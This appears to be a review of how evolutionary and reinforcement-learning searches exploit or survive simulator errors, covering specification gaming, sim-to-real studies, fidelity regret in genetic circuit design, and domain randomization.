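Sims had a different problem with walking. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a tower of height H topples about its foot, its centre moves about H/2 to one side, which gives an average speed of about H/20 per second, so taller towers score higher. Real towers fall the same way, so a perfect simulator would have given these creatures nearly the same scores. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

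Krcah, who evolved jumping creatures on another simulator, ran into this twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some runs produced a long pole with heavy blocks on top, which kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air. This improved the score nearly tenfold without a jump.

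Re-scoring at higher fidelity would expose the twitching swimmers but not the falling towers, because the towers' scores are correct. Someone has to watch the behaviour or change how it is scored. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, and they think a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common way evolution surprises its users. If they are right, much of what researchers call cheating is no reason to prefer an accurate simulator to a fast one.

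### Valid surprises

The best-known valid surprise in the collection is a robot that walks on its elbows. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to recover within minutes from damage such as a missing leg. Before any damage, they used MAP-Elites to build a large set of gaits in simulation. The grid had one feature for each foot, the share of time it spent on the ground, and each feature had five levels, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Each gait's score was the distance the robot covered in five simulated seconds.

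Each gait was defined by 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. A search of 40 million simulated evaluations took about two weeks on one 16-core computer and filled roughly 13,000 cells. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought such a gait was impossible, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

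This gait would probably also work in a more accurate simulator. The elbows are solid parts that can push against the ground, and the movement does not seem to need energy that the simulator adds by mistake. But the published pictures show the simulated robot, so the argument that the elbow walk is valid is based on mechanics, not on a physical trial.

Cully and colleagues tested other gaits from the collection on the physical robot. With no damage, the robot reached a median of 0.32 metres per second, against 0.24 for a standard gait the team had designed by hand. With a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or with two legs missing, the median was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, while the standard gait managed 0.05 or less. The robot typically tried three gaits without damage and eight with it before settling on one that worked well. These results show that the collection contained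 many useful gaits, but not what share of the 13,000 would work.

We can't tell whether a slower search would have found the elbow walk, because the totals of filled cells don't show whether the elbow cell filled early or late. A physical trial took about eight seconds, so 40 million of them would have taken ten years without a break. In simulation, the search had filled a median of 10,670 cells after 1 million evaluations and 12,968 after 20 million. This suggests that with a simulator 40 times slower, which would have completed 1 million evaluations in the same two weeks, the search would have missed around 2,300 types of gait, or less than a fifth. The remaining gaits would also have had less time to improve. With a simulator 10,000 times slower, the search would have had 4,000 evaluations and could have filled at most 4,000 cells.

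The disabled gripper is a less certain case. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box around. Instead, the search found a movement in which the arm pushed the box towards its base, brought the gripper in close and swept it quickly across the table. The blow forced the fingers open around the box, and the arm carried it off.

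Lehman and colleagues put this story in the debugging group, although they do not identify a bug. On a real arm, the trick would depend on how strongly the disabled fingers resist and how well they hold the box afterwards. Simulators handle contact such as grasping badly, so a better simulator might keep the behaviour or remove it. A trial on a physical arm would show whether the behaviour is real.

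Other cases in the collection sort as follows.

| Search | What it produced | Likely effect of a more accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier | A force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle stop | Removes it |
| Game characters learning to walk around walls | A wiggle that carried them straight up the walls | Removes it |
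| Low-energy structures of carbon atoms | All the atoms at one point in space | Removes it, although the first repair only led to another impossible structure |
| A system of lenses | A design twice as good as the best known ones, with one lens over 20 metres thick | Keeps it, because nobody had limited the thickness |
| A robot arm whose main motor a bug had switched off | A sharp swing of the elbow that turned the whole arm by inertia | Probably keeps it |

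The table does not match the four groups exactly. The collection lists the carbon atoms under misspecified goals, but the physicists' energy model was wrong when atoms came too close together, so the problem was fidelity. The arm with the dead motor is in the debugging group, but its movement looks physically sound.

In two other cases the surprising behaviour was clearly real. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and scored them in the physical world. They expected the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel, but many of the robots spun towards the light instead. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough, and it coped better with differences between individual robots.

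In the second case, which involved no physics, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program to pass on the right one of several input signals, but it seemed to have too few rules to do this. His team suspected a bug and tested the program on every possible input, and it was correct every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. This kind of check is possible only when there are few enough inputs to try them all.

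### Surprises that a simple simulator hides

The exploits above all relied on something in the simulator that the real world lacks. A simulator can also leave out real effects, and the search then misses surprising behaviours that depend on them.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and no clock. Many people thought this would be impossible, because each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones have periods about 100,000 times as long. A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate. The computer loaded it onto the physical chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output voltage. A population of 50 over 5,000 generations required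 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, or about 14 days. The whole experiment took two to three weeks and produced a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. His program picked a cell at random, froze its output at a constant value and measured the circuit again. It released the cell if the circuit did worse and otherwise left it frozen. Some of the cells that it could not freeze without making the circuit worse had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced the rest of the circuit through something other than the normal wiring, probably a very local interaction with their neighbours.

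An ordinary logic simulator treats every cell as a switch and lets cells affect one another only through wires. Those cells would do nothing in such a simulator, so a search that relied on it could not have found a design that used them, however many candidates it tested.

Thompson's approach had the highest possible fidelity, but only to one chip in one room. Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and depended on peculiarities of that chip, so the design would have been useless to an engineer who needed a thousand copies. Even testing in reality can produce solutions that fail elsewhere, unless the tests vary the conditions.

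Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a stranger case. Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, without capacitors. He used ten transistors on a board whose connections a computer could switch. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so to get the search started he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial, and amplifying them.

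The radio resulted partly from a misspecified goal, because the score rewarded amplification and Layzell wanted oscillation. The behaviour was also real, and only a simulator that modeled the radio waves in that room could have produced it. Bird and Layzell conclude that evolving new kinds of sensor in simulation is practically impossible, since the programmer must decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device.

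Their experiments partly support this. The oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the physical circuit. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground. A simulation did reproduce that behaviour once it included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. A simulator can therefore reproduce a physical trick that someone has already discovered and added to the model, but a search in that simulator could not have discovered it first.

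This limit affects circuits more than walking robots. The elbow walk surprised its discoverers although it needed only solid bodies, motors and contact with the ground, all of which the simulator already contained. A wider search in a fast simulator can find surprising combinations of the effects it includes, but not behaviours that depend on an effect it leaves out. A somewhat more accurate simulator may leave out that effect as well.

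### How often simulated behaviour survives in reality

The anecdotes do not show what share of surprises were errors. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, which is more likely to include funny failures and brilliant solutions than a gait that worked slightly worse than expected. They also point out that researchers usually fix a bug and publish only the final experiment, so many exploits never reach the literature. Valid surprises can also go unreported if researchers mistake them for bugs and patch them away. The equal split between exploits and valid surprises in the earlier illustration is therefore still an assumption. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but that would not show how many of the surprises were real.

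Studies that build evolved designs come closer to showing which behaviours are real. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, note that only a small fraction of the whole robots Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved and built in 2000 performed as expected. For their own experiment, Rosser's team used flapping wings, which each needed about a dollar of materials and two hours of assembly, so they could build more wings than earlier studies had built robots.

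Rosser and colleagues chose a fast, rough simulator over detailed fluid calculations so that they could search more widely. The simulator divided each wing into a few flat strips joined by springs and calculated the force on each strip with a simple formula. The formula left out wake capture, the force that a wing gains by moving back through air it has just disturbed. The team searched for wings with high lift that needed little power and torque, and kept a range of compromises between these aims. They built 13 of the evolved wings, flapped them five times a second on a test rig and measured the lift.

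Five of the 13 wings produced more lift than the simulator had predicted, two produced about 10 percent less, and six produced less than half of the predicted lift. Seven of the 13, or 54 percent, came close to their predictions or beat them. The team picked the wings to cover a range of complexity and predicted lift, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 81 percent.

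The wings that failed were mostly those the simulator ranked highest. The five with the most simulated lift, from 10.1 to 13.9 grams, produced between 1.8 and 4.5 grams on the rig. These were long wings with three to five strips, and Rosser and colleagues think that small errors in the strips compounded. The wing with the most measured lift, 10.1 grams, had the lowest simulated lift of the 13, at 2.9 grams. Across the 13 wings, the correlation between simulated and measured lift is about −0.6, so picking the highest simulated score would have been worse than picking at random. The correlation over the whole search may have been much better, since these wings were all finalists.

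The rough search still found three wings that produced more lift than the best hand-designed one, which produced 6.4 grams. Rosser and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly good results to wake capture, which their simulator did not model. The best wing was therefore a real surprise, although its main advantage did not show up in simulation. The search kept it because the algorithm also rewarded low power and torque, whereas a search for simulated lift alone would have discarded it.

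## Experiments that compare cheap and accurate simulation at the same budget

Rosser's team found its best wing with a rough simulator, but nobody ran a search with an accurate simulator for the same computing time. Researchers seldom make that comparison because it requires running the whole search twice. Two studies did make it. In a 2022 study of robot navigation, the faster, less accurate simulator gave clearly better results. In a 2026 study of genetic circuits, which simulator did better depended on the set of genetic parts and on the property the designer cared about.

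### Robots trained without moving their legs

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained four-legged robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building without a map. Each robot had a depth camera and a sensor that tracked its position relative to the goal. Once a second, a *policy* (a decision-making program, here a neural network) set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in the simulator, receives rewards for progress and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more.

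This team kept improving one policy with increasing amounts of simulated experience, so breadth here means how much experience that policy gets. An evolutionary search instead scores thousands of separate designs. The experiment therefore tests the value of a fast simulator, but it is weaker evidence about the value of trying many different designs.

Truong and colleagues simulated the robot's movement in two ways. In the simplified version, the simulator calculated where the robot would be after a second at the chosen speed and put it there without moving its legs, or left it in place if it would have hit something. In the full-physics version, a walking controller turned the chosen speed into joint torques 240 times a second, and the simulator calculated the contact forces on the feet. They did this in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, and for three robots, Unitree's A1 and AlienGo and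 Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained three policies for each combination, giving each policy three days on eight graphics processors.

They then tested the policies on 1,100 simulated routes. The policies trained in simplified simulation did best, even in tests with full physics, which they had not been trained on. The A1 policies from iGibson succeeded in 62.1 percent of attempts after simplified training and 24.2 percent after full-physics training.

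In another comparison on the A1, Truong and colleagues trained one policy in full physics for seven days and another in a simplified simulator for three. The full-physics policy got 50 million steps of experience and the other got 500 million, so the simplified simulator ran about 23 times as many steps per day. The policy trained in it had a success rate 12 points higher when tested in full physics.

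The final test used a real Spot in an office lobby. Three policies from each training setup attempted the same five routes, so each setup had 15 attempts. The table leaves out one of the four simplified setups, which also succeeded every time. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Training | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success in the real lobby | Commands per attempt | Near-collisions per attempt |
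|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| Full physics, iGibson | 20% | 68% | 77 | 13 |
| Simplified motion, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |
| Simplified motion with separate speed errors | 80% | 100% | 27 | 3 |
| Simplified motion with combined speed errors | 80% | 100% | 23 | 3 |

Fifteen successes in 15 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 82 percent, and five routes through one lobby are a narrow test. But the four simplified setups together had no failures in 60 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

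### Why the detailed physics lost

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. Policies trained in the simplified simulator got more experience, and those trained with full physics overfitted to details that exist only in the simulator.

It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. The team trained both A1 policies to convergence, when further training stops helping much. If the full-physics policy had really levelled off at 50 million steps, more experience in the same simulator would have added little, and more of the gap would have to come from the physics.

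There is separate evidence that policies trained with full physics overfit to their simulator. A1 policies trained this way in Habitat succeeded 49.8 percent of the time there and 22.3 percent in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. On the real Spot, the full-physics policies chose low speeds and often got stuck near obstacles. The simulated walking controller could become unstable at high speed, but the real one did not, so the policies had probably learned to be more cautious than the real robot required. The extra physics had given the training process more errors to adapt to. A search can therefore exploit errors in a slow simulator too, and it may gather too little experience there to overcome them.

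The detailed simulator may not have had the higher fidelity. Boston Dynamics does not publish Spot's walking controller, so the team trained with a different one, and the simulated robot walked differently from the real Spot. The table is consistent with this explanation, because simulated and real success were close for the simplified policy and far apart for the iGibson full-physics policies. The two full-physics setups also ranked in the wrong order in the simulated lobby.

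In the simulated tests, the team used a better walking controller that was too slow for training. This put the full-physics policies at a disadvantage, because they too faced a controller they had not trained with. When the team repeated the tests with the training controller, the simplified policies still did better in every case except the A1 trained in iGibson.

A small amount of real data improved the simplified simulator and barely slowed it. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 differences between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, and added random errors of the same size during training. The robot's score on the standard measure of path efficiency rose from 83.2 to as much as 88.8 out of 100.

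They limit their conclusion to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands, such as "move forwards at half a metre a second". They exclude dexterous manipulation and low-level walking, for which they think high-fidelity simulators are essential. Spot's manufacturer had already built a walking controller, so the policy did not have to learn how to move the legs. A search for new gaits could not use a simulator in which the legs do not move.

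### What robot studies have found since

Later work supports that exception. *GS-Playground* compares settings by training a four-legged robot to walk, with the same number of steps in each run. With a single physics update per control step, the simulator IsaacLab ran faster but never reached a competitive reward. Contact also matters when a robot arm handles objects. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) compares policies trained on 50 simulated demonstrations with either estimated physical properties or implausible default ones. The implausible properties cut real-world success from 85 to 51 percent at wiping, and from 69 to 54 percent at picking up and placing soft objects.

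*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested extreme values of gravity, friction and bounciness. Realistic physics raised real-world success, but by less than realistic images did. None of these manipulation results measures a trade-off between accuracy and speed, because a simulation with the wrong friction runs as fast as one with the right friction. They show that accuracy is useful when it takes no extra computation per step.

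Simplified motion can also give misleading results in navigation. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) compares 16 controllers that a language model wrote for a four-legged robot, half of them with a research paper as context. Under simplified motion, six of the eight controllers written with the paper completed every trip, compared with five of the eight written without it. Under simulated physics, the counts were two with the paper and seven without. The paper therefore appeared to help slightly in the fast simulator and to do a lot of harm in the slower one. Each controller had only one physics run, so the second conclusion is also uncertain.

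In *KinematicRL*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain one cause of such errors. Simplified simulators let a robot change speed instantly, which no real robot can do, and this matters most among moving people. They instead have the policy choose accelerations rather than speeds, which reduces the position error that builds up over a short time step Δt from the order of Δt to the order of Δt²/2. The motion remains simple to calculate, so this is another way to make a fast simulator more accurate without making it much slower. Sudden changes of speed probably mattered less for Spot, which moved among furniture at no more than half a metre a second.

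Simplified physics may also have an advantage besides speed. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that realistic motor limits can stop a heavy robot from learning at all. A large humanoid needs stiff joints to hold up its own weight, and the required stiffness grows with the fourth power of its size, while motor torque grows only with the third. Doubling the size therefore requires 16 times the stiffness but provides only 8 times the torque, so the random movements a policy tries early in training soon hit the motors' limits.

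In a position paper with one case study, a team trained a humanoid called Apollo in a simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A policy then learned to imitate those movements in a carefully validated simulator, and the team ran that policy on the real robot. The paper gives no success rates and doesn't compare this policy with one trained only in the validated simulator.

### Paying for accuracy in advance

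Some recent teams avoid choosing between a fast simulator and an accurate one by running the accurate one for a while, training a neural network to imitate it, and then searching in the network. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, did this for a policy that steers a car along a planned path, including over ice. Their accurate driving simulator, BeamNG, ran about 2 steps a second, and the policies they trained in it directly did not learn the task within a comparable budget. They recorded eight hours of driving in BeamNG and trained networks to predict the car's next movement. These networks ran about 6,000 steps a second and covered 150 million steps in about seven hours, in which BeamNG would have covered about 50,000. The team used a different training algorithm in BeamNG, so the comparison is not exact, but with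 a 3,000-fold difference in speed, the networks were almost certainly the better use of the budget.

Gu and colleagues then tested the policies in BeamNG and found that the most accurate network had not produced the best policy. After ten predicted steps, a flexible network with no built-in physics was off by 21 cm on average, compared with 33 cm for a network constrained by tyre physics. Yet on dry asphalt, the flexible network's policy changed its steering almost five times as much from one step to the next. On a track with patches of ice, a policy from a version of the physics-based network covered 83 percent of the track before losing control, compared with 59 percent for the policy from the matching flexible network. Gu and colleagues suggest that the flexible network's policy may have exploited small errors in that network.

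Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, separated the effect of accuracy from that of computation more cleanly. Singh made 18 copies of a published network that simulates a four-legged robot and trained each copy further on new data. The copies have the same structure, so they need the same computation per step. All 18 predicted the robot's movement better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk, but those trained in 13 of the 18 copies failed. Singh tested the policies in a hand-built physics model, with one robot and one gait on flat ground, and not on a physical robot.

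In an underwater test, more accurate physics led to much better policies. Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, wanted to train a small underwater vehicle with realistic drag. An accurate fluid calculation took about 100 seconds for each combination of speeds, so covering every combination would have taken decades. Instead, they calculated drag separately for straight movement and for rotation, each of which took about two days on 48 processors, and trained networks on the results. The networks estimate drag 700,000 times as fast as the fluid calculation. Their average force error was 8 newtons, against 18 for a common shortcut that treats the vehicle as a box. Training a policy with the networks took 15 minutes or less.

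In the ocean, the policy trained on the networks had a median tracking error 19 percent lower than the policy trained on the box model, and it used 31 percent less control effort. The team then added 0.9 kg to the vehicle's stern and tested it in a tank, where the network-trained policy reached all its target points and the policies from two simpler drag models reached none of 15. Roche and colleagues did not hold the total budget equal, because the fluid calculations came on top of the training time. An engineer who needs only one policy has to run all those calculations for it, while one who trains policies for many vehicle set-ups can reuse them as long as the hull stays the same.

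*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) compares ways of choosing between simulators at the same budget, using a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. The less accurate simulators, which used less of the budget per run, had gravity 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times as strong as the accurate one. Choosing a simulator each round did better than spending the whole budget on either the least or the most accurate one. Moving steadily from low to high fidelity did nearly as well when the budget was large. Stronger gravity does not make a simulation run faster, so the researchers presumably decided themselves how much of the budget each simulator would use.

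### Measuring what a cheap simulator loses

Robot experiments cannot show how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, because nobody knows the best one. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, chose genetic circuit design, a problem small enough to score every design. A genetic circuit is a set of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell to carry out a logical operation, such as making a protein only when two chemicals are present. Designers build it from a library of gates, which are genetic parts whose behaviour biologists have already measured. When the circuit layout is fixed, a design is a choice of three or four gates. Flynn enumerated 21,362 designs from five libraries, which cover yeast and two species of bacteria.

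The fast simulator calculates each gate's average output and scores how far the circuit's "on" signal stands above its "off" signal. A more detailed simulator tracks how outputs vary across individual cells and scores signal quality. Another estimates how much the circuit slows the cell's growth. In the timings Flynn used for budgets, one signal-quality evaluation took as long as 67.4 fast ones, and one growth evaluation took as long as 2.2.

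*Fidelity regret* is the quality lost by trusting the cheap simulator's favourite. If s_ref is the accurate score and d_cheap is the design that the cheap simulator ranks highest, then

regret = max over all designs d of s_ref(d) − s_ref(d_cheap).

Dividing the regret by the difference between the best and worst scores in the accurate simulation gives a normalized regret from 0 to 1. If the best design scores 0.9, the worst scores 0.4 and the design ranked first by the low-fidelity simulation scores 0.6, the regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the normalized regret is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

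Flynn calculated normalized regret for 72 combinations of library, circuit layout and accurate score. The mean was 0.369, and regret was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only 6. Picking a valid design at random would give about 0.54, so the cheap simulator helped but still lost, on average, more than a third of the available range.

For the yeast library, mean regret was much higher for growth (0.801) than for signal quality (0.113). The fast simulator leaves out the burden on the cell, and it favours some gates that slow growth. A more accurate calculation of the average signal would not fix that. Much of the regret in the study therefore comes from a missing goal rather than inaccurate physics, as when Sims's creatures evolved into towers that fell over.

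This loss grew when the search ran for more rounds with feedback. Flynn asked language models to propose circuits and returned the low-fidelity score after each round so that they could improve. Mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. Regret showed no similar rise when the models simply made many proposals and the one with the highest low-fidelity score was selected. In a check on one yeast circuit, Flynn scored the same selected designs on growth and on a measure of signal separation. Regret for growth, where the low-fidelity simulator's top-ranked design was not the best one, rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search went on. Regret for signal separation, where the top-ranked design was the best one, fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

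### The same two seconds, spent differently

Flynn then gave each search the equivalent of 2.0 seconds of computing, enough for about 2,100 cheap evaluations, 970 growth evaluations or 32 signal-quality evaluations. Each average covers 40 runs, half with an evolutionary algorithm and half with a learning algorithm. The table shows the share of the regret that each search recovered. A score of 0 means the search only matched the design the cheap simulator ranks highest, 1 means it found the best design, and a negative score means it did worse than the cheap simulator's top design.

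| Library and property | Price ratio | Cheap simulator only | Accurate simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, signal quality | 67.4 | −0.72 | −2.17 |
| *E. coli*, signal quality | 67.4 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Yeast, growth | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| *E. coli*, growth | 2.2 | −0.72 | 0.56 |

For signal quality, accurate-only search did worse than cheap-only search in yeast and better in *E. coli*. Flynn explains the yeast result by noting that 32 evaluations were too few for either algorithm to move away from its starting point. The figure of −2.17 makes the accurate-only search in yeast look worse than it was, because the cheap favourite was already good there, with a normalized regret of at most 0.133. The accurate-only search therefore fell short of the best design by at most about 0.42 of the full range, and the cheap-only search by at most about 0.23.

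Flynn also tried switching simulators partway through the search on the yeast library. For growth, starting with the less accurate simulator and switching to the accurate one after a quarter of the budget recovered 0.89, a little less than using the accurate one throughout. Starting with the accurate simulator and switching halfway through the budget recovered only 0.17, because the search ended by optimizing the wrong score. For signal quality, no schedule was clearly better than using only the less accurate simulator.

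The most successful simple rule was to use 34 percent of the budget to re-score the low-fidelity simulator's top designs with the accurate one, then keep the best. With a budget equal to 32 accurate evaluations, that means re-scoring about 11 designs. Flynn tested the rule on 360 combinations of library, layout, property and budget, and measured its excess regret, which is the regret beyond the lowest that any strategy could achieve. The mean was 0.016, compared with 0.305 for using only the low-fidelity simulator and 0.034 for using only the accurate one.

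The rule beat the cheap simulator in 330 of the 360 tests. Against accurate-only selection it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses rather than winning more often. Flynn chose the 34 percent using the same data that was used to test it, and no one has checked it on an outside library.

Flynn calculated the accurate scores from laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody measured the whole circuits, so the "best" design is only the best according to a more detailed model. Flynn also counted each set of gates once, in a fixed order. When Flynn tried every order in eight combinations, regret stayed above zero in all of them but changed by 0.27 on average, and the worst case fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The method can be applied to other fields more safely than the individual numbers can.

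### What decided the winner

Evaluation time and correlation together account for the circuit results. By the best-of-N formula, the fast search should win if its correlation with the accurate score exceeds m(n) ÷ m(N). For signal quality, m(32) ÷ m(2,100) is 2.07 ÷ 3.45, or 0.60. Flynn's rank correlation for the yeast library was 0.74, measured on a slightly smaller circuit, and the fast search won. For the *E. coli* library it was 0.53, or 0.59 after correcting a misprint in the published data, and the accurate search won. For growth, two seconds covers so many accurate evaluations that the break-even correlation is 0.94. The actual correlations were 0.26 and −0.02, and the accurate search won both times. The formula predicts the winner in all four cases, although it assumes random draws and these searches built on earlier results. Four cases from one study are too few to establish it as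 a rule.

For Spot, the extra physics modeled a walking controller that the real robot did not use, and the real controller already handled the part that the simplified version left out. The policy therefore got less experience from the slower simulation and gained little accurate information from the added detail. The slower simulation might have been worthwhile if the team had been able to simulate Spot's own controller, but their experiment could not test that.

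In walking and wiping, the result depends on the contact forces, and more steps with the wrong forces only teach the policy the wrong movement. For the car and the underwater vehicle, direct accurate simulation was so slow that a search could hardly start, so the useful choice was which parts of the accurate physics to copy into a fast model. The underwater team copied the drag, which the vehicle's movement depended on. The driving team's most accurate copy trained a worse policy than one with a larger prediction error, so a low average error was not enough to choose the copy. The team found this by running the finished policies in BeamNG.

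## Blocking exploits without a slower simulator

A simulator's errors harm a search only if the winning candidate depends on them. Engineers can therefore keep a fast, flawed simulator and change the search so that candidates relying on the errors score badly or never appear. Several methods do this, but each also excludes some candidates that would have worked.

### Making the errors unreliable

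Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that a simulator only has to be accurate about the effects that a particular controller uses. The programmer lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Jakobi calls this list the base set. Everything else in the simulator is filler, which the program needs in order to run but which has no counterpart in reality. He argues that a controller will work on the real robot if it meets two conditions:

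- It relies on the base set alone and ignores the filler.
- It tolerates the errors in the simulator's model of the base set, since nobody can model even a few interactions perfectly.

Random variation pushes the search towards controllers that don't rely on the filler and can tolerate errors in the base set. Before each trial, the program redraws the filler so widely that a controller relying on it succeeds in some trials and fails in others. It also redraws the constants of the base set, over a narrower range that reflects how wrong the programmer thinks they might be. A controller's score is its average over several trials, so selection favours controllers that succeed every time.

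The variation has to happen between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues added the same amount of noise to every trial, and it was more than the real robot experiences. The search found controllers that used the noise to score well in simulation but failed on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. At the T-junction at the end, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulator modeled only straight corridors. When the robot had gone far enough down the first, the program moved it into the middle of a second, facing the wall. A real robot at that point would have the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore replaced the sensor readings from that stretch of wall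 with filler values, which were high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It simulated 17 months of driving in about 4 hours, some 3,000 times faster than real time. Jakobi then ran one of the evolved networks on the real robot 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and the robot turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was outside the simulated range, which started at 13 cm.

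His second robot carried a camera and had to drive to a white triangle and avoid a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different rates. The simulator barely modeled light. A pixel aimed at the dark wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, a pixel aimed at either shape returned 14 to 15, and a pixel aimed at the floor or ceiling could return any value. The evolved network succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that other researchers had previously evolved on the physical robot were about 80 percent reliable under steady lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

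That comparison favours the crude simulator, but Jakobi had also had to change the type of neural network, because the original type repeatedly failed to evolve the ability to cope with the randomness. If the variation is more than the controllers can handle, the search finds no working controller.

Minimal simulation also removes every solution that depends on an effect the programmer left out. Jakobi concedes that evolution loses the chance to use whatever features of the environment might help, and he gives Thompson's evolved chip as an example of what that freedom can produce. In his later work on an eight-legged robot with 16 motors, *Running Across the Reality Gap*, he modeled the robot's movement accurately only for successful walking, with the body off the ground and the supporting legs pushing the same way. Clashing legs and dragging bellies are hard to simulate, and a good walker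 avoids them, so he didn't try to get them right. He reports perfect transfer to the real robot. But he had decided beforehand what good walking looks like, so a search in this simulator could not have found a gait like the six-legged robot's elbow walk.

The programmer also has to judge what to randomize and by how much. Mouret and colleagues complain that Jakobi gave no general method for this, so each new simulator needs many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning, especially for legged robots.

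### Domain randomization and its limits

Robotics researchers now use the same idea on a larger scale and call it *domain randomization*. For each simulated run, the training program draws new values for properties such as friction, body mass, motor strength or the colours in a camera image. Random colours stop a policy from relying on colour, and random friction makes it tolerate errors in the friction model. Truong and colleagues used a simple version when they added random speed errors to Spot's simplified simulator.

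Varying the physics between trials leaves the time per simulated step about the same, but each candidate needs more runs. Jakobi's maze controllers had ten trials each, so the same computing time covered a tenth as many controllers as it would have with one trial each. The benefit is that an exploit has to work under many versions of the physics. If it works in one version out of five, its chance of succeeding in all ten trials is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

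The protection is weaker if the score is an average with no upper limit. Suppose an ordinary gait covers 1 metre in every version, while an exploit covers 10 metres in one version out of five and nothing in the others. The exploit averages 2 metres and scores higher. Judging each gait by its worst trial would reject the exploit, but it would also reject a gait that works very well on the real floor and fails on a floor the robot will never walk on.

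Randomization also doesn't fix errors that all the versions share. Varying the density of the water would probably not have stopped Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, because the Euler method would have added energy at every density.

Mild randomization in a simulator can fail badly to produce controllers that work on real robots. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, evolved neural networks to control swarms of 20 small wheeled robots in five tasks, including foraging and gathering in a shelter. They ran each evolutionary algorithm, from a very basic one to some of the most advanced, ten times per task. All the algorithms used the standard precautions of simulator noise and random starting conditions. The networks performed well in simulation, but on the real robots they did at best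 slightly better than random movement, and the differences between the algorithms disappeared.

These precautions are milder than Jakobi's, since he also drew new random values for the model's constants before each trial. Hasselmann and colleagues think two errors in particular caused the problem. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls where real ones got stuck, and they were all identical, whereas real robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors.

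The simulator was otherwise reasonably faithful. Robots that moved at random did about as well in reality as in simulation, because no search had fitted their behaviour to the simulator's errors.

### Restricting what the search can express

Hasselmann and colleagues also tested a method called Chocolate with the same simulator and the same number of simulation runs. Its performance fell much less on the real robots, where it did significantly better than all the evolved neural networks. The size of the reality gap therefore depended on the search as well as the simulator.

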